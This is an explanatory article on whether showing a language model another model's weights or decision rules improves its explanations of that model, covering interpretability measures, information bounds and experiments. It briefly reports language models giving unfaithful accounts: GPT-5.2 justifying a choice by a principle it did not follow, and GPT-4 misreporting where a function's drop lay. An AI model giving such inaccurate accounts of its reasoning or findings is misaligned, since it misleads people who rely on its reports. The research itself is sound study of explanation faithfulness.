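# Does giving a language model access to a model's weights or decision rules improve its explanations of that model's behaviour?

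## What is being compared: explanations from examples and explanations from a model's insides

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write explanations of other machine-learning models. For example, a hospital might want a plain English description of how a program predicts which patients have diabetes. The hospital could show a language model a list of patients with the program's prediction for each. It could also include the program's internals, which are the numbers or rules the program learned in training, printed as text. Adding the internals does not necessarily make the explanation more accurate.

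Anyone who has a program's weights or decision rules can work out its prediction for any patient, while a list of example patients leaves open what it predicts for everyone else. But people can make mistakes when working out a prediction, even for tiny models. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people small models laid out as diagrams or arithmetic worksheets and asked for the output on one input. Guessing would have been right half the time. Of the 930 people who passed a check on effort and attention, 717 got a decision tree right, 592 a logistic regression and 556 a small neural network. The researchers then changed the input slightly and asked for the new output, without providing blanks for redoing the arithmetic. On the neural network, 499 of the 930 were right, which is statistically no better than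 guessing.

More detail about a model can even make people worse at anticipating its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using models of New York apartment prices. Everyone given a model saw the same predictions, but some also saw its coefficients, the numbers by which it multiplies each feature of the apartment. People anticipated the predictions best when they saw the coefficients of a two-feature model, and worst when they saw all eight coefficients of a larger one, apparently because the detail overwhelmed them.

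Language models can fail in a similar way. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, describe one that received the printed equation y = 2.98·x0 + 1.97·x1 + 0.03·x2 + 0.01 and four questions about it. It answered three correctly but failed the other, which asked for the value of x0 that produces a desired output. With the other two inputs at zero, solving for x0 takes one subtraction and one division.

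### Three kinds of target model

The *target model* is the model whose behaviour needs explaining, and the *explainer* is the language model that writes the explanation. Many of the experiments use three kinds of target model, all small by current standards. A diabetes classifier with two inputs, blood glucose (in mg/dL) and body mass index (BMI), can show how the three kinds differ. Its numbers are invented.

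A **logistic regression** multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant called the intercept:

z = −10 + 0.05 × glucose + 0.10 × BMI

The sum z is the *log-odds* of diabetes, or the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of diabetes. The model converts z to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then outputs 1 (diabetic) if p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A patient with glucose 150 and BMI 31 has z = −10 + 7.5 + 3.1 = 0.6, so p is about 0.65 and the output is 1. Three numbers define the whole model, and a little algebra turns them into a rule in words: the output is 1 when glucose plus twice the BMI exceeds 200.

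A **decision tree** has no sums, only thresholds. Each branching point, or split, compares one input with a cut-off, and each path ends in a leaf that holds the output. scikit-learn's *export_text*, a function in a widely used programming library, prints a tree's rules as text. For a two-level diabetes tree the result would look roughly like this:

```
|--- glucose <= 140
|    |--- BMI <= 38 : class 0
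|    |--- BMI >  38 : class 1
|--- glucose > 140
|    |--- BMI <= 26 : class 0
|    |--- BMI >  26 : class 1
```

A reader needs two comparisons per patient to follow the tree. Larger trees take more steps, and the number depends on the path through the tree. In an example from Slack and colleagues, the same tree took 17 elementary operations on one input and 32 on another.

A **multilayer perceptron** is a simple neural network. Between the inputs and the output it has one or more layers of *hidden units*. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (its bias) and bends the result with a fixed curve. One common curve is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With three hidden units, the diabetes network would compute

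h_j = tanh(b_j + w_j1 × glucose + w_j2 × BMI), for j = 1, 2, 3

z = c + v_1·h_1 + v_2·h_2 + v_3·h_3

and then turn z into a probability exactly as the regression does. That is already 13 learned numbers: six input weights, three biases, three output weights and the final constant c. The count grows quickly. The smallest networks in Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, have 11 inputs and eight hidden units, which makes 105 numbers, and the largest have 38,401.

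The network is harder to interpret than the regression for reasons besides its size. In the regression, 0.05 is the effect of glucose on the log-odds, whatever the other inputs are. In the network, glucose acts through every hidden unit, and its effect depends on the BMI. Many different lists of weights also produce the same function. Reordering the hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and so does flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). With eight hidden units, these changes give more than ten million different lists of weights for the same function. Liu and Yang rearranged networks in this way to check whether an explainer was reading the function or only the pattern of numbers.

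### The same model in two prompts

Here is a prompt that asks for an explanation of the logistic regression from eight examples:

```
A logistic regression model predicts whether a patient has
diabetes (1 = yes, 0 = no) from glucose (mg/dL) and BMI.

Sample of patients with the model's outputs:
glucose   BMI   output
   85      24      0
  168      34      1
  110      29      0
  150      31      1
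  126      41      1
   99      36      0
  145      23      0
  182      28      1

Task: Describe how the model decides. Use numerical ranges,
not words like "high" or "low".
```

The version with internals has one more paragraph before the task:

```
Model information: weight for glucose 0.05, weight for BMI 0.10,
intercept -10. The output is 1 if the probability exceeds 0.5.
```

The layout follows *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025), in which language models described how two classifiers differ, with and without a paragraph on the classifiers' internals. For logistic regressions, the paragraph gave the weights and intercepts; for decision trees, the splits and decision rules as text; and for multilayer perceptrons, the number of layers and units, the activation function, and all the weights and biases.

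An explainer with only the eight patients might write that the model outputs 1 when glucose is above 125, unless BMI is below 25. This fits every line of the sample. It is also wrong: a patient with glucose 130 and BMI 28 has a log-odds of −0.7, so the model outputs 0. (The two-level tree would also have produced exactly these eight outputs, so the sample cannot even settle which of the two models it came from.)

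With the extra paragraph, an explainer that does the algebra can give the exact rule, glucose plus twice BMI above 200. An explainer that skips the algebra may do worse than it would without the paragraph. It could see that the BMI weight is double the glucose weight and wrongly conclude that BMI matters twice as much. Glucose has the larger effect across these eight patients because it ranges over 97 points and BMI over only 18, so glucose moves the log-odds by up to 4.85 and BMI by up to 1.8.

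### Kinds of access

The eight-patient prompt gives the explainer *sample access*, meaning a fixed set of inputs with the target model's outputs and no way to get more. Under *query access*, the explainer chooses inputs and obtains the outputs. It could try glucose 130 with BMI 28, see a 0, and discard the bad rule. The usual term "black-box" does not distinguish the two. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) uses it for explainers that can query the target model on any input. Evidence that the weights help an explainer with only eight samples would not show that they help one that can run the model as often as it likes.

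*White-box access* means that the explainer also receives the model's internals, or measurements computed from them, such as a score for how much each input field affected a decision. Camburu expects that black-box explanations may be less accurate, because a black-box explainer can pick up correlations between inputs and predictions that have little to do with how the model works. Camburu also observes in the same thesis that one could always "explain" a neural network by writing out its full chain of functions, but this would be no use to a human.

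An explainer with access to a model's weights also tends to have tools for calculation. If it can run code on the weights, it can compute the model's output for thousands of inputs, and may succeed because of those outputs alone. Liu and Yang therefore tested three arrangements: weights in the prompt with no tools, a calculator that holds the weights, and the same calculator offering only the network's predictions. Comparing the last two shows what the weights add once the explainer can compute.

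### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Comparing explanations requires a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people. People often confuse the two. The paper imagines a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

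Language models are prone to writing plausible explanations that aren't faithful to the target model, because they have read so much about the subjects that target models deal with. For example, "The model flags patients with raised blood sugar and obesity, both known risk factors for diabetes" is medically sound and reads well. But it could be written without looking at the model, and it doesn't tell the reader whether the model would flag a patient with glucose 130 and BMI 28. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that measures of faithfulness should not rely on human opinions of an explanation's quality. Nor should they rely on the correct answers to the task, since an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the model will be wrong somewhere.

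Even a model that anyone can read in full may have more than one faithful explanation for its behaviour. Camburu gives the example of a toy program that scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good"; failing that, 0.7 if it contains "nice"; failing that, 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. A review that contains "nice" and "good" but not "very good" gets 0.7. Camburu considers it legitimate to say either that "good" didn't matter, because it played no part in this score, or that it did, because without "nice" it would have kept the score at 0.6 instead of 0.

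Researchers cannot directly observe a large network's reasoning, so they use indirect measures to judge explanations of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these measures rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states a condition that any such measure has to meet, which is that an explanation must be able to fail it.

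### Predicting the outputs as a test

The most common measure meets that condition. Give the explanation to a *simulator*, usually a second language model, and ask it to predict the target model's outputs on new inputs. The share that it gets right is the *simulation accuracy*. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, state the principle behind it: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The word "help" calls for a baseline, so their simulators predict twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

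normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a simulator gets 80 of 100 new diabetes patients right with no explanation and 90 with one, the normalised gain is 0.10/0.20, or 50%. A score of 0 means the explanation made no difference to the simulator's accuracy, and a negative score means it lowered it. Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 language models explaining their own answers and found gains of 11% to 37%.

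The baseline matters because a simulator can predict some outputs from background knowledge alone. One with some medical knowledge will predict diabetes at glucose 182 whatever the explanation contains. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave simulators only a description of a text-classification task and the names of the classes. On several datasets the simulators still matched more than 70% of the target model's outputs, even though the target model had got half of the test cases wrong. Replacing the class names with neutral labels removes that shortcut, but the top score then went to "explanations" that merely revealed which class each label stood for.

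Averages also obscure individual explanations that mislead. Mayne and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all of their simulators to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove straight on and explained this by a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

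An explanation's score also depends on the choice of test inputs. The bad rule about glucose above 125 scores 100% on any set of new patients who resemble the original eight closely enough. Mayne and colleagues draw their test cases from real datasets, changing at most two features at a time, and acknowledge that the result depends on which cases they pick.

The most fundamental gap concerns how a model reaches its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which is easy to doubt. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which multiply correctly but not in the way most people do. A deep enough tree could also match the diabetes regression for every whole-number glucose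 and BMI reading. "Glucose plus twice BMI above 200" would then earn a perfect score as an explanation of either model, even though the tree never adds anything. Poché and colleagues accordingly treat simulation as a measure of how useful an explanation is, and faithfulness as a separate property.

Access to a model's internals therefore raises an explainer's score on this test only to the extent that it helps predict the model's outputs. An explainer that used the printed rules to describe correctly how the tree works would score no higher than one that guessed an equally predictive formula from samples.

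## What internals can add in principle

A model's internals can improve an explanation only if they contain information that examples of its behaviour don't, and the explainer can extract it. Sometimes a handful of examples is enough to determine every weight, so the weights add nothing. In other cases the weights contain far more information than the examples, but using it takes thousands of multiplications.

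### Recovering a linear model from its outputs

Suppose the diabetes regression returns its log-odds instead of 0 or 1. An explainer without access to the model's parameters has three unknowns to find: the glucose weight w1, the BMI weight w2 and the intercept b. Each patient's log-odds gives one equation in these unknowns.

100·w1 + 20·w2 + b = −3 (glucose 100, BMI 20)

140·w1 + 20·w2 + b = −1 (glucose 140, BMI 20)

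100·w1 + 30·w2 + b = −2 (glucose 100, BMI 30)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 40·w1 = 2, so w1 is 0.05. Subtracting the first from the third gives 10·w2 = 1, so w2 is 0.10, and b is then −10. The explainer now has every parameter of the model, so printing the weights in its prompt would add no information.

A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 equations are enough as long as none is redundant. Patients at (100, 20), (120, 25) and (140, 30) would not be enough, because they lie on a straight line and the third log-odds follows from the other two. Random patients rarely line up, so a fixed sample works about as well here as choosing which patients to query. Probabilities also work, since they can be converted into log-odds.

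*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that customers of paid prediction services could copy the models behind them this way. Copying a logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave practically the same probabilities as the originals. Neural networks were harder to copy because their equations are not linear, so a solver can stop at a solution that is close but not exact. For a network with 2,225 unknown numbers, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised agreement to 99.96%.

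All of this depends on the model returning a number. If it returns only labels, they determine the weights and intercept only up to a common scale factor, however many labels are collected. For example, multiplying both weights and the intercept in the diabetes regression by ten raises the probability for the patient with glucose 150 and BMI 31 from 0.65 to 0.998, but every patient keeps the same label. The missing scale doesn't matter if the explanation only has to predict labels, which depend on the ratios of the weights to each other and to the intercept.

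Even the ratio of the BMI weight to the glucose weight is hard to estimate from a small sample of labels. In the example prompt, a rule of the form "glucose plus k times BMI exceeds some cut-off" reproduces all eight patients' outputs for any k between about 1.06 and 10.2, given a suitable cut-off. The true k is 2, which an explainer with the printed weights can calculate by dividing 0.10 by 0.05.

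We can also find k by querying the model. If we hold BMI at 30 and vary glucose, the label flips at 140. At a BMI of 20, it flips at 160. Ten points of BMI therefore count as much as 20 of glucose, so k is 2. This takes more queries than solving equations. With labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries per linear model, some 50 times as many as equation solving took. A more efficient method, which repeatedly retrained a copy of the model on the inputs the copy was least certain about, reached 99% agreement with the original after 827 queries.

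### Recovering a tree's thresholds

A decision tree's output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so the thresholds can't be found by solving equations. If a patient with glucose 126 gets a 0 and the patient with the next-highest glucose, 145, gets a 1, the threshold could be anywhere in between.

If the input's range has length 1 and n samples are scattered over it at random, a guess at the threshold of a single split will be off by about 1/(2n) on average. The samples cut the range into gaps with an average length of about 1/n. The threshold is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, so the gap it lands in has an average length of about 2/n. A guess at the middle of that gap misses by a quarter of the gap's length on average.

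An explainer that can query the model can test the middle of the range, keep the half that contains the jump, and repeat. After n queries, the remaining interval is 1/2^n of the range, and its midpoint is off by at most 1/2^(n+1) of the range. If glucose runs from 80 to 200 mg/dL, ten random samples locate the threshold to within about 6 mg/dL on average, and ten queries locate it to within 0.06 mg/dL.

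Deeper splits are harder to locate from samples because fewer samples reach them. The BMI cut-off of 38 in the diabetes tree affects only patients with glucose of 140 or less. If every split divides the patients evenly, one patient in eight reaches any given split on the fourth level. In a sample of ten, that is about one patient, which is hardly any evidence of where the cut-off lies.

Working out which inputs a tree uses takes much less information than recovering the whole tree. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained language models to follow hidden decision trees. They point out that one of these trees with d levels uses only d input fields but has 2^d − 1 splits, so a four-level tree has four fields and 15 splits. There are 210 ways to choose four fields out of ten, so naming the right four takes just under eight bits. Ten yes-or-no outputs carry at most ten bits, which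 might be just enough to identify the fields but would leave very little for the thresholds.

Free querying can recover whole trees, but it can also miss splits. Tramèr and colleagues' method changes one input at a time and searches for the points where the result changes. The more efficient version copied a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves exactly, using 1,150 queries. But the search finds a threshold only if the results at the two ends differ. In the diabetes tree, a patient with a BMI of 20 gets a 0 at every glucose level, so a search along glucose for that patient would miss the split at 140. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this problem by using the confidence score that came with each label to tell leaves apart. On a tree with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score, the basic version of their method still produced a copy that was wrong on about 14% of random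 inputs. They did not try to extract trees from labels alone. A printed tree avoids this problem because it shows every leaf, including leaves that hardly any patient reaches.

### A ceiling on the gain

Zhong and colleagues prove a general limit on what internals can add. It uses the following quantities:

- D is the set of examples.
- V is the target model's own explanation of its behaviour, if it has given one.
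- W is the white-box signal, such as the printed weights.
- X is a new input, and Y is the target model's output on it, 0 or 1.
- Acc*(D, V) is the highest accuracy that any predictor of Y could reach from D, V and X. Acc*(D, V, W) is the same with W added.
- I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information: how much W reduces the average uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. The unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip contains ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

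The limit is

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The left side holds because a predictor that receives W can ignore it. For the right side, let η be the probability that Y is 1 given everything except W, and η′ the probability once W is included. The best predictor picks the more likely output, so its accuracy is ½ plus the average distance of its probability from ½. Adding W can therefore raise the accuracy by no more than the average of |η′ − η|. For a yes-or-no output, |η′ − η| is the *total variation distance* between the two forecasts. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half their Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two forecasts are. When this bound is averaged over all cases, Jensen's inequality allows the average to be moved inside the square root, where the average divergence equals the mutual information.

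Suppose that after studying some examples, a perfect reader is certain about 80% of new patients and has even odds on the other 20%. Seeing the printed rules would make the reader certain about every patient. The mutual information is then 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.139 nats, and the limit is √0.069, or about 26 percentage points. Accuracy actually rises by only 10 points, from 90% to 100%, so the limit can be quite loose and does not predict the actual gain. It is most useful when it is zero. If D already contains three well-chosen log-odds from the diabetes regression, W adds no information about Y, and no reader can gain anything from the weights. The same is true if V already states the full rule and the reader has reason to believe it.

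### Having information and being able to use it

Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with unlimited computation. Real explainers have limited computation, which Shannon's standard definition of information doesn't account for. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's definition, the encrypted messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted ones, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone who can't break the code.

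Their alternative starts from a family F of predictors that the reader can actually run. Let H_F(Y | W) be the lowest average surprise that any predictor in F can achieve when it sees W, where surprise is −log of the probability it gave to the true output. Let H_F(Y) be the same without W. Then

usable information = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | W)

If F contains every possible predictor, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information. If F contains fewer predictors, the quantity can be close to zero even when mutual information is high. Computation can also increase it, which is impossible for mutual information. For example, decrypting a message adds no Shannon information but makes the message usable.

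A neural network's weights are a bit like the encrypted message for an explainer that can't reliably do long arithmetic. They determine every output, but the explainer may predict no better with them than without them. Running the network in code is like decrypting the message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only what a reader can use beyond what another variable provides. If that variable is the set of examples, an experiment that compares prompts with and without weights estimates roughly this quantity.

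Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, can never be negative, but only because they require every reader to be able to ignore W and predict as before. A language model may not be able to do this, and the apartment-price experiment showed that people can't always do it either. The lower bound of zero in Zhong and colleagues' inequality is therefore not guaranteed for a real explainer, which may well do worse with the weights than without them.

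### Questions that stay hard with the whole model in hand

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyses how much computation it takes to answer four explanatory questions about a single prediction when the model is fully known. The models take yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No polynomial-time method is known for NP-complete or coNP-complete questions, and most researchers believe that none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete questions are probably harder still.

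| Question about one prediction | Decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that flips the output? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Are these particular input values enough to settle the output? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of input values that settles the output? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
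| If some values are fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a 1? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

This mostly agrees with the common view that trees and linear models are easier to understand than neural networks. Depth also seems to matter. Barceló and colleagues show that, for networks whose weights have few digits, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with six, provided an unproved assumption about complexity classes holds.

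The third question, however, is hard for trees and easy for linear models. In a linear model, one can rank the input values by how much each pushes towards the output, then select them in that order until the remaining values can't reverse it. A tree has no such ranking. Its printed path gives a set of values that settles the output, but often not the smallest such set. For a patient with glucose 120 and BMI 20, the path through the diabetes tree is "glucose at most 140, BMI at most 38". The BMI alone is enough, because patients with a BMI of 20 also get a 0 when their glucose is above 140.

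A tree's path is easy to trim until nothing more can be removed, as *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes, but the result may still be longer than necessary. If the values only need to settle the output with high probability, even approximating the size of the smallest set is hard, according to *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023). The fourth question, counting, is hard to answer exactly for linear models, but Barceló and colleagues show that a good approximation is easy to compute for them and not for neural networks.

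However, an explainer usually has to describe the whole model, and that changes the ranking. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied which inputs are enough to determine the output in every case, meaning the inputs the model ever uses. This is easy for trees but coNP-complete for both linear models and neural networks.

Consider a model with four yes-or-no inputs, weighted 4, 6, 10 and 1. It adds the weights of the inputs that are "yes" and outputs 1 if the total reaches a cut-off. If the cut-off is 11, the last input matters because the other weights can add up to 10, one short of the cut-off. If the cut-off is 9, the last input never matters because the other weights can't add up to 8. Its weight is 1 in both cases, so checking whether it matters requires searching through sums of the other weights, and the number of sums doubles with each added input.

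These are worst-case results, and the target models in the experiments are often small enough to avoid the worst case. A model with 11 yes-or-no inputs has only 2,048 possible cases, and a short program can check every one. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) identifies conditions, such as a small number of rules or a short explanation, under which hard questions about trees and rule lists become manageable. Questions can also become easier when they cover only a fixed dataset instead of every possible input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that, in this setting, it is easy to find a set of inputs that settles the output of any model, including a neural network, with a required average probability and from which no input can be dropped. An explainer using this method would need to run the model but not read its weights.

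### Why a coefficient is not an importance score

Ranking a linear model's inputs by their coefficients can mislead, because the coefficients depend on the units. In the diabetes regression, with glucose in mg/dL, the ranking wrongly puts BMI ahead of glucose. Many countries measure glucose in mmol/L, and one mmol/L is 18 mg/dL. In those units the glucose coefficient is 0.90, nine times that of BMI, although the model's output for every patient is the same.

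Some inputs have no common unit. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) gives the example of comparing a little more work experience with a change of gender. A common remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the input's standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. Across the eight patients, this gives 1.6 for glucose and 0.6 for BMI, and the glucose figure is the same in either unit. But calculating the standard deviations requires the patients' data as well as the weights.

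An input's contribution to one patient's prediction also differs from its coefficient, which gives the effect of a small change in the input. For the patient with glucose 150 and BMI 31, glucose contributes 7.5 to the log-odds and BMI contributes 3.1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes this distinction and states that coefficients can be read as importance only if the inputs are on the same scale and uncorrelated.

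The requirement that inputs be uncorrelated is more troublesome. Suppose that a glucose meter drifts, so that its reading is the true glucose plus an error, and that a second input records the error. A good model subtracts the error from the reading, with weights of 0.05 for the reading and −0.05 for the error. Going by the coefficients, the two inputs are equally important, and a larger error makes diabetes less likely. Neither conclusion sensibly describes how the model treats patients, because when the error goes up, so does the reading, and the output stays the same.

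Statisticians call an input like the recorded error a *suppressor*. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that suppressors are common in real data. For instance, a disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age, and a model could still put weight on age because normal blood pressure depends on age. They conclude that nobody can interpret a model's weights properly without knowing how its inputs are related.

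For linear models, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes a correction that replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. In the drifting meter example, the recorded error then scores zero, assuming it is unrelated to the true glucose, while the reading gets a nonzero score. But computing the covariance still requires data on patients.

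Zero coefficients can mislead as well. *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (2009) explains that when two inputs are nearly identical, some training methods tend to give all the weight to one, more or less at random, while others split it almost equally. An explainer might wrongly treat the input with the zero coefficient as unrelated to the outputs.

### What to expect from the experiments

Access to internals should help most when the explainer has a few samples that show only the model's output label. The benefit should shrink as the number of samples grows, and for small models it should nearly vanish if the explainer can query the model freely or if the outputs are log-odds.

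Printed tree rules seem the most likely to improve explanations, because a model can follow them using only comparisons and they give the thresholds that samples leave vague, especially at the tree's lower levels. Regression weights should help a model that uses them to work out the decision boundary, but may hurt one that reads them as importance scores. The weights should also help more alongside samples than alone, because samples show how the inputs vary and which ones move together.

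A multilayer perceptron's weights contain all the information needed to determine its behaviour, but a language model without tools can use very little of it, so adding the weights to a prompt should make little difference. Access to a calculator should make the weights more useful, though Liu and Yang's comparison may show that most of the improvement comes from the predictions the calculator produces.

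A signal that only points to the inputs a model uses should improve an explainer's list of those inputs more than its predictions of the model's behaviour, because the explainer still wouldn't know the model's thresholds.

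## How well language models explain from inputs and outputs alone

Adding a model's internals to a prompt is worthwhile only if the explainer then does better than it would with examples or queries alone. Language models have quickly become better at explaining without internals. In 2023, GPT-4 could roughly rank the inputs of a small model after seeing 16 samples. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra used only the predictions of models trained on data from more than 11,000 stroke patients to write formulas that closely reproduced those models.

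### Ranking inputs from 16 samples

Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, asked GPT-4 which inputs mattered most to a target model's prediction for one person. They made small random changes to that person's data and recorded the target model's output for each altered version. The prompt contained 16 altered versions with their outputs. They labelled the inputs A, B, C and so on, so that GPT-4 could not rely on what it already knew about subjects such as criminal records. In one version of the prompt they told GPT-4 to think about the question, and in another they told it to score each input from 0 to 100 and insert it into a running ranking.

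For logistic regressions, the researchers compared GPT-4's ranking of the inputs with the regression's coefficients. *Feature agreement* is the share of the true top inputs that also appear among the explainer's top inputs. *Rank agreement* is the share that appear there in the same position. If the three largest coefficients belong to A, B and C, in that order, and the explainer answers B, A, D, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is zero.

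A neural network has no coefficients to compare the explainer's ranking with, so the researchers measured a *prediction gap*, which is how far the network's probability moved when they added noise to some inputs and held the others constant. They added noise to the inputs that the explainer ranked highest, where a good ranking produces a large gap. They also tested adding noise only to the inputs ranked as unimportant, where a good ranking produces a small gap.

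Kroeger and colleagues compared GPT-4 with established methods, including LIME and SHAP, neither of which needs the model's weights. LIME fits a simple linear model to the target model's outputs around one example, and SHAP divides a prediction among the input features. On a dataset of defendants released on bail, GPT-4 with the step-by-step prompt had a feature agreement of 0.76 for the logistic regression. A random ranking scored 0.31, SHAP 0.47 and LIME 1.00. LIME used 1,000 samples, and with 16 it did about as well as GPT-4. SHAP scored low partly because feature agreement is based on the model's coefficients, while SHAP measures each feature's contribution to the prediction.

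For the neural network trained on the same data, disturbing the inputs that GPT-4 ranked highest changed the network's predicted probability by 0.146. The change was 0.149 when the inputs were ranked by the network's gradients and 0.092 when they were ranked at random. Using the network's internals, in the form of gradients, was therefore almost no better than using GPT-4's ranking. But this is an easy test, because a ranking doesn't include the directions of the inputs' effects or any thresholds.

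GPT-4 also had trouble ranking inputs that were nearly tied. With the simpler prompt, it identified the top input for the bail regression only about 1% of the time, because it tended to list near-equal inputs alphabetically.

In a third version of the prompt, the examples included rankings already produced by an established method. Four such examples were enough for GPT-4 to imitate the method. But when the rankings came from gradients, GPT-4 was no longer explaining from outputs alone.

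### More samples, but not better explanations

In Kroeger and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4's rankings became less faithful as the number of samples grew, even though more samples should help or at least do no harm. LIME's rankings did not become less faithful. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 handled long prompts badly. It also gave fewer usable answers with more samples.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, found a similar limit and compared it with the best performance the examples allowed. Their targets were short programs that process lists of numbers, rules that generate strings of letters, and an economic formula for which of two baskets of goods a consumer prefers. GPT-4o saw between 2 and 100 random examples and had to work out the rule. Its scores stopped improving after around ten examples.

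Programs that used Bayesian inference kept improving as they saw more examples. They had an advantage because the set of candidate rules they searched included the right one, but their improvement still means the extra examples contained information that GPT-4o didn't use. The gap between information and usable information therefore exists for examples as well as for weights.

Some of the errors were basic. One program returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o concluded that it sorted the list and returned the third-smallest. The first example rules this out: for 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 the program returned 5, but the third-smallest number is 51. Human annotators attributed 17 of 20 failed explanations of programs to this kind of overcomplication. With the economic formula, 16 of 20 failures came from overlooking the data, as when GPT-4o proposed weights without checking them against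 the examples.

### Choosing what to test

Geng and colleagues then gave GPT-4o ten examples and let it choose up to 50 queries. Its scores rose on all three kinds of target. GPT-4o did worse when it received the same queries and answers as a fixed list than when it chose the queries itself, so better data was not the only reason for the improvement. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, gained little from GPT-4o's queries but benefited from making its own.

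Part of the benefit may come from GPT-4o analysing its results after every five queries, since the fixed list left those analyses out. In a separate comparison, adding such analyses raised its score from 43 to 51 on programs and from 24 to 35 on string rules. Querying did not improve GPT-4o's explanations on a board game where it had to set up a position, propose a move and predict the result.

People show a similar pattern. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked adults to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. When the machine needed two objects at once, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right ones, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. Among language models that ran their own tests, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 two-object trials, while DeepSeek's chat model did so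 once.

An explainer that can query the target still has to choose the right queries. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions, which the models could run on inputs they chose. GPT-4 explained the functions best, but it failed to describe 48% of them adequately.

Some of the functions score how closely a word relates to a hidden concept. GPT-4 identified the concept 56% of the time when it chose its own queries. It tended to begin with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which give no information about a function that responds only to arachnids. It succeeded 89% of the time when it made no queries and researchers instead gave it the function's scores for ten words. Two of those words came from a list that people had written for the concept, so a fixed sample can work better than free querying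 if someone who knows the answer picks the sample. For functions that link facts, such as countries to capitals, GPT-4 scored 78% with queries, 74% with supplied examples and 92% with both.

GPT-4 also missed exceptions that affected only a small range of inputs, and it sometimes misreported its findings. For example, one function dropped from 9.7 to 0.7 at around x = 6. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, so its results included the drop, but its description placed it between −6 and 0.

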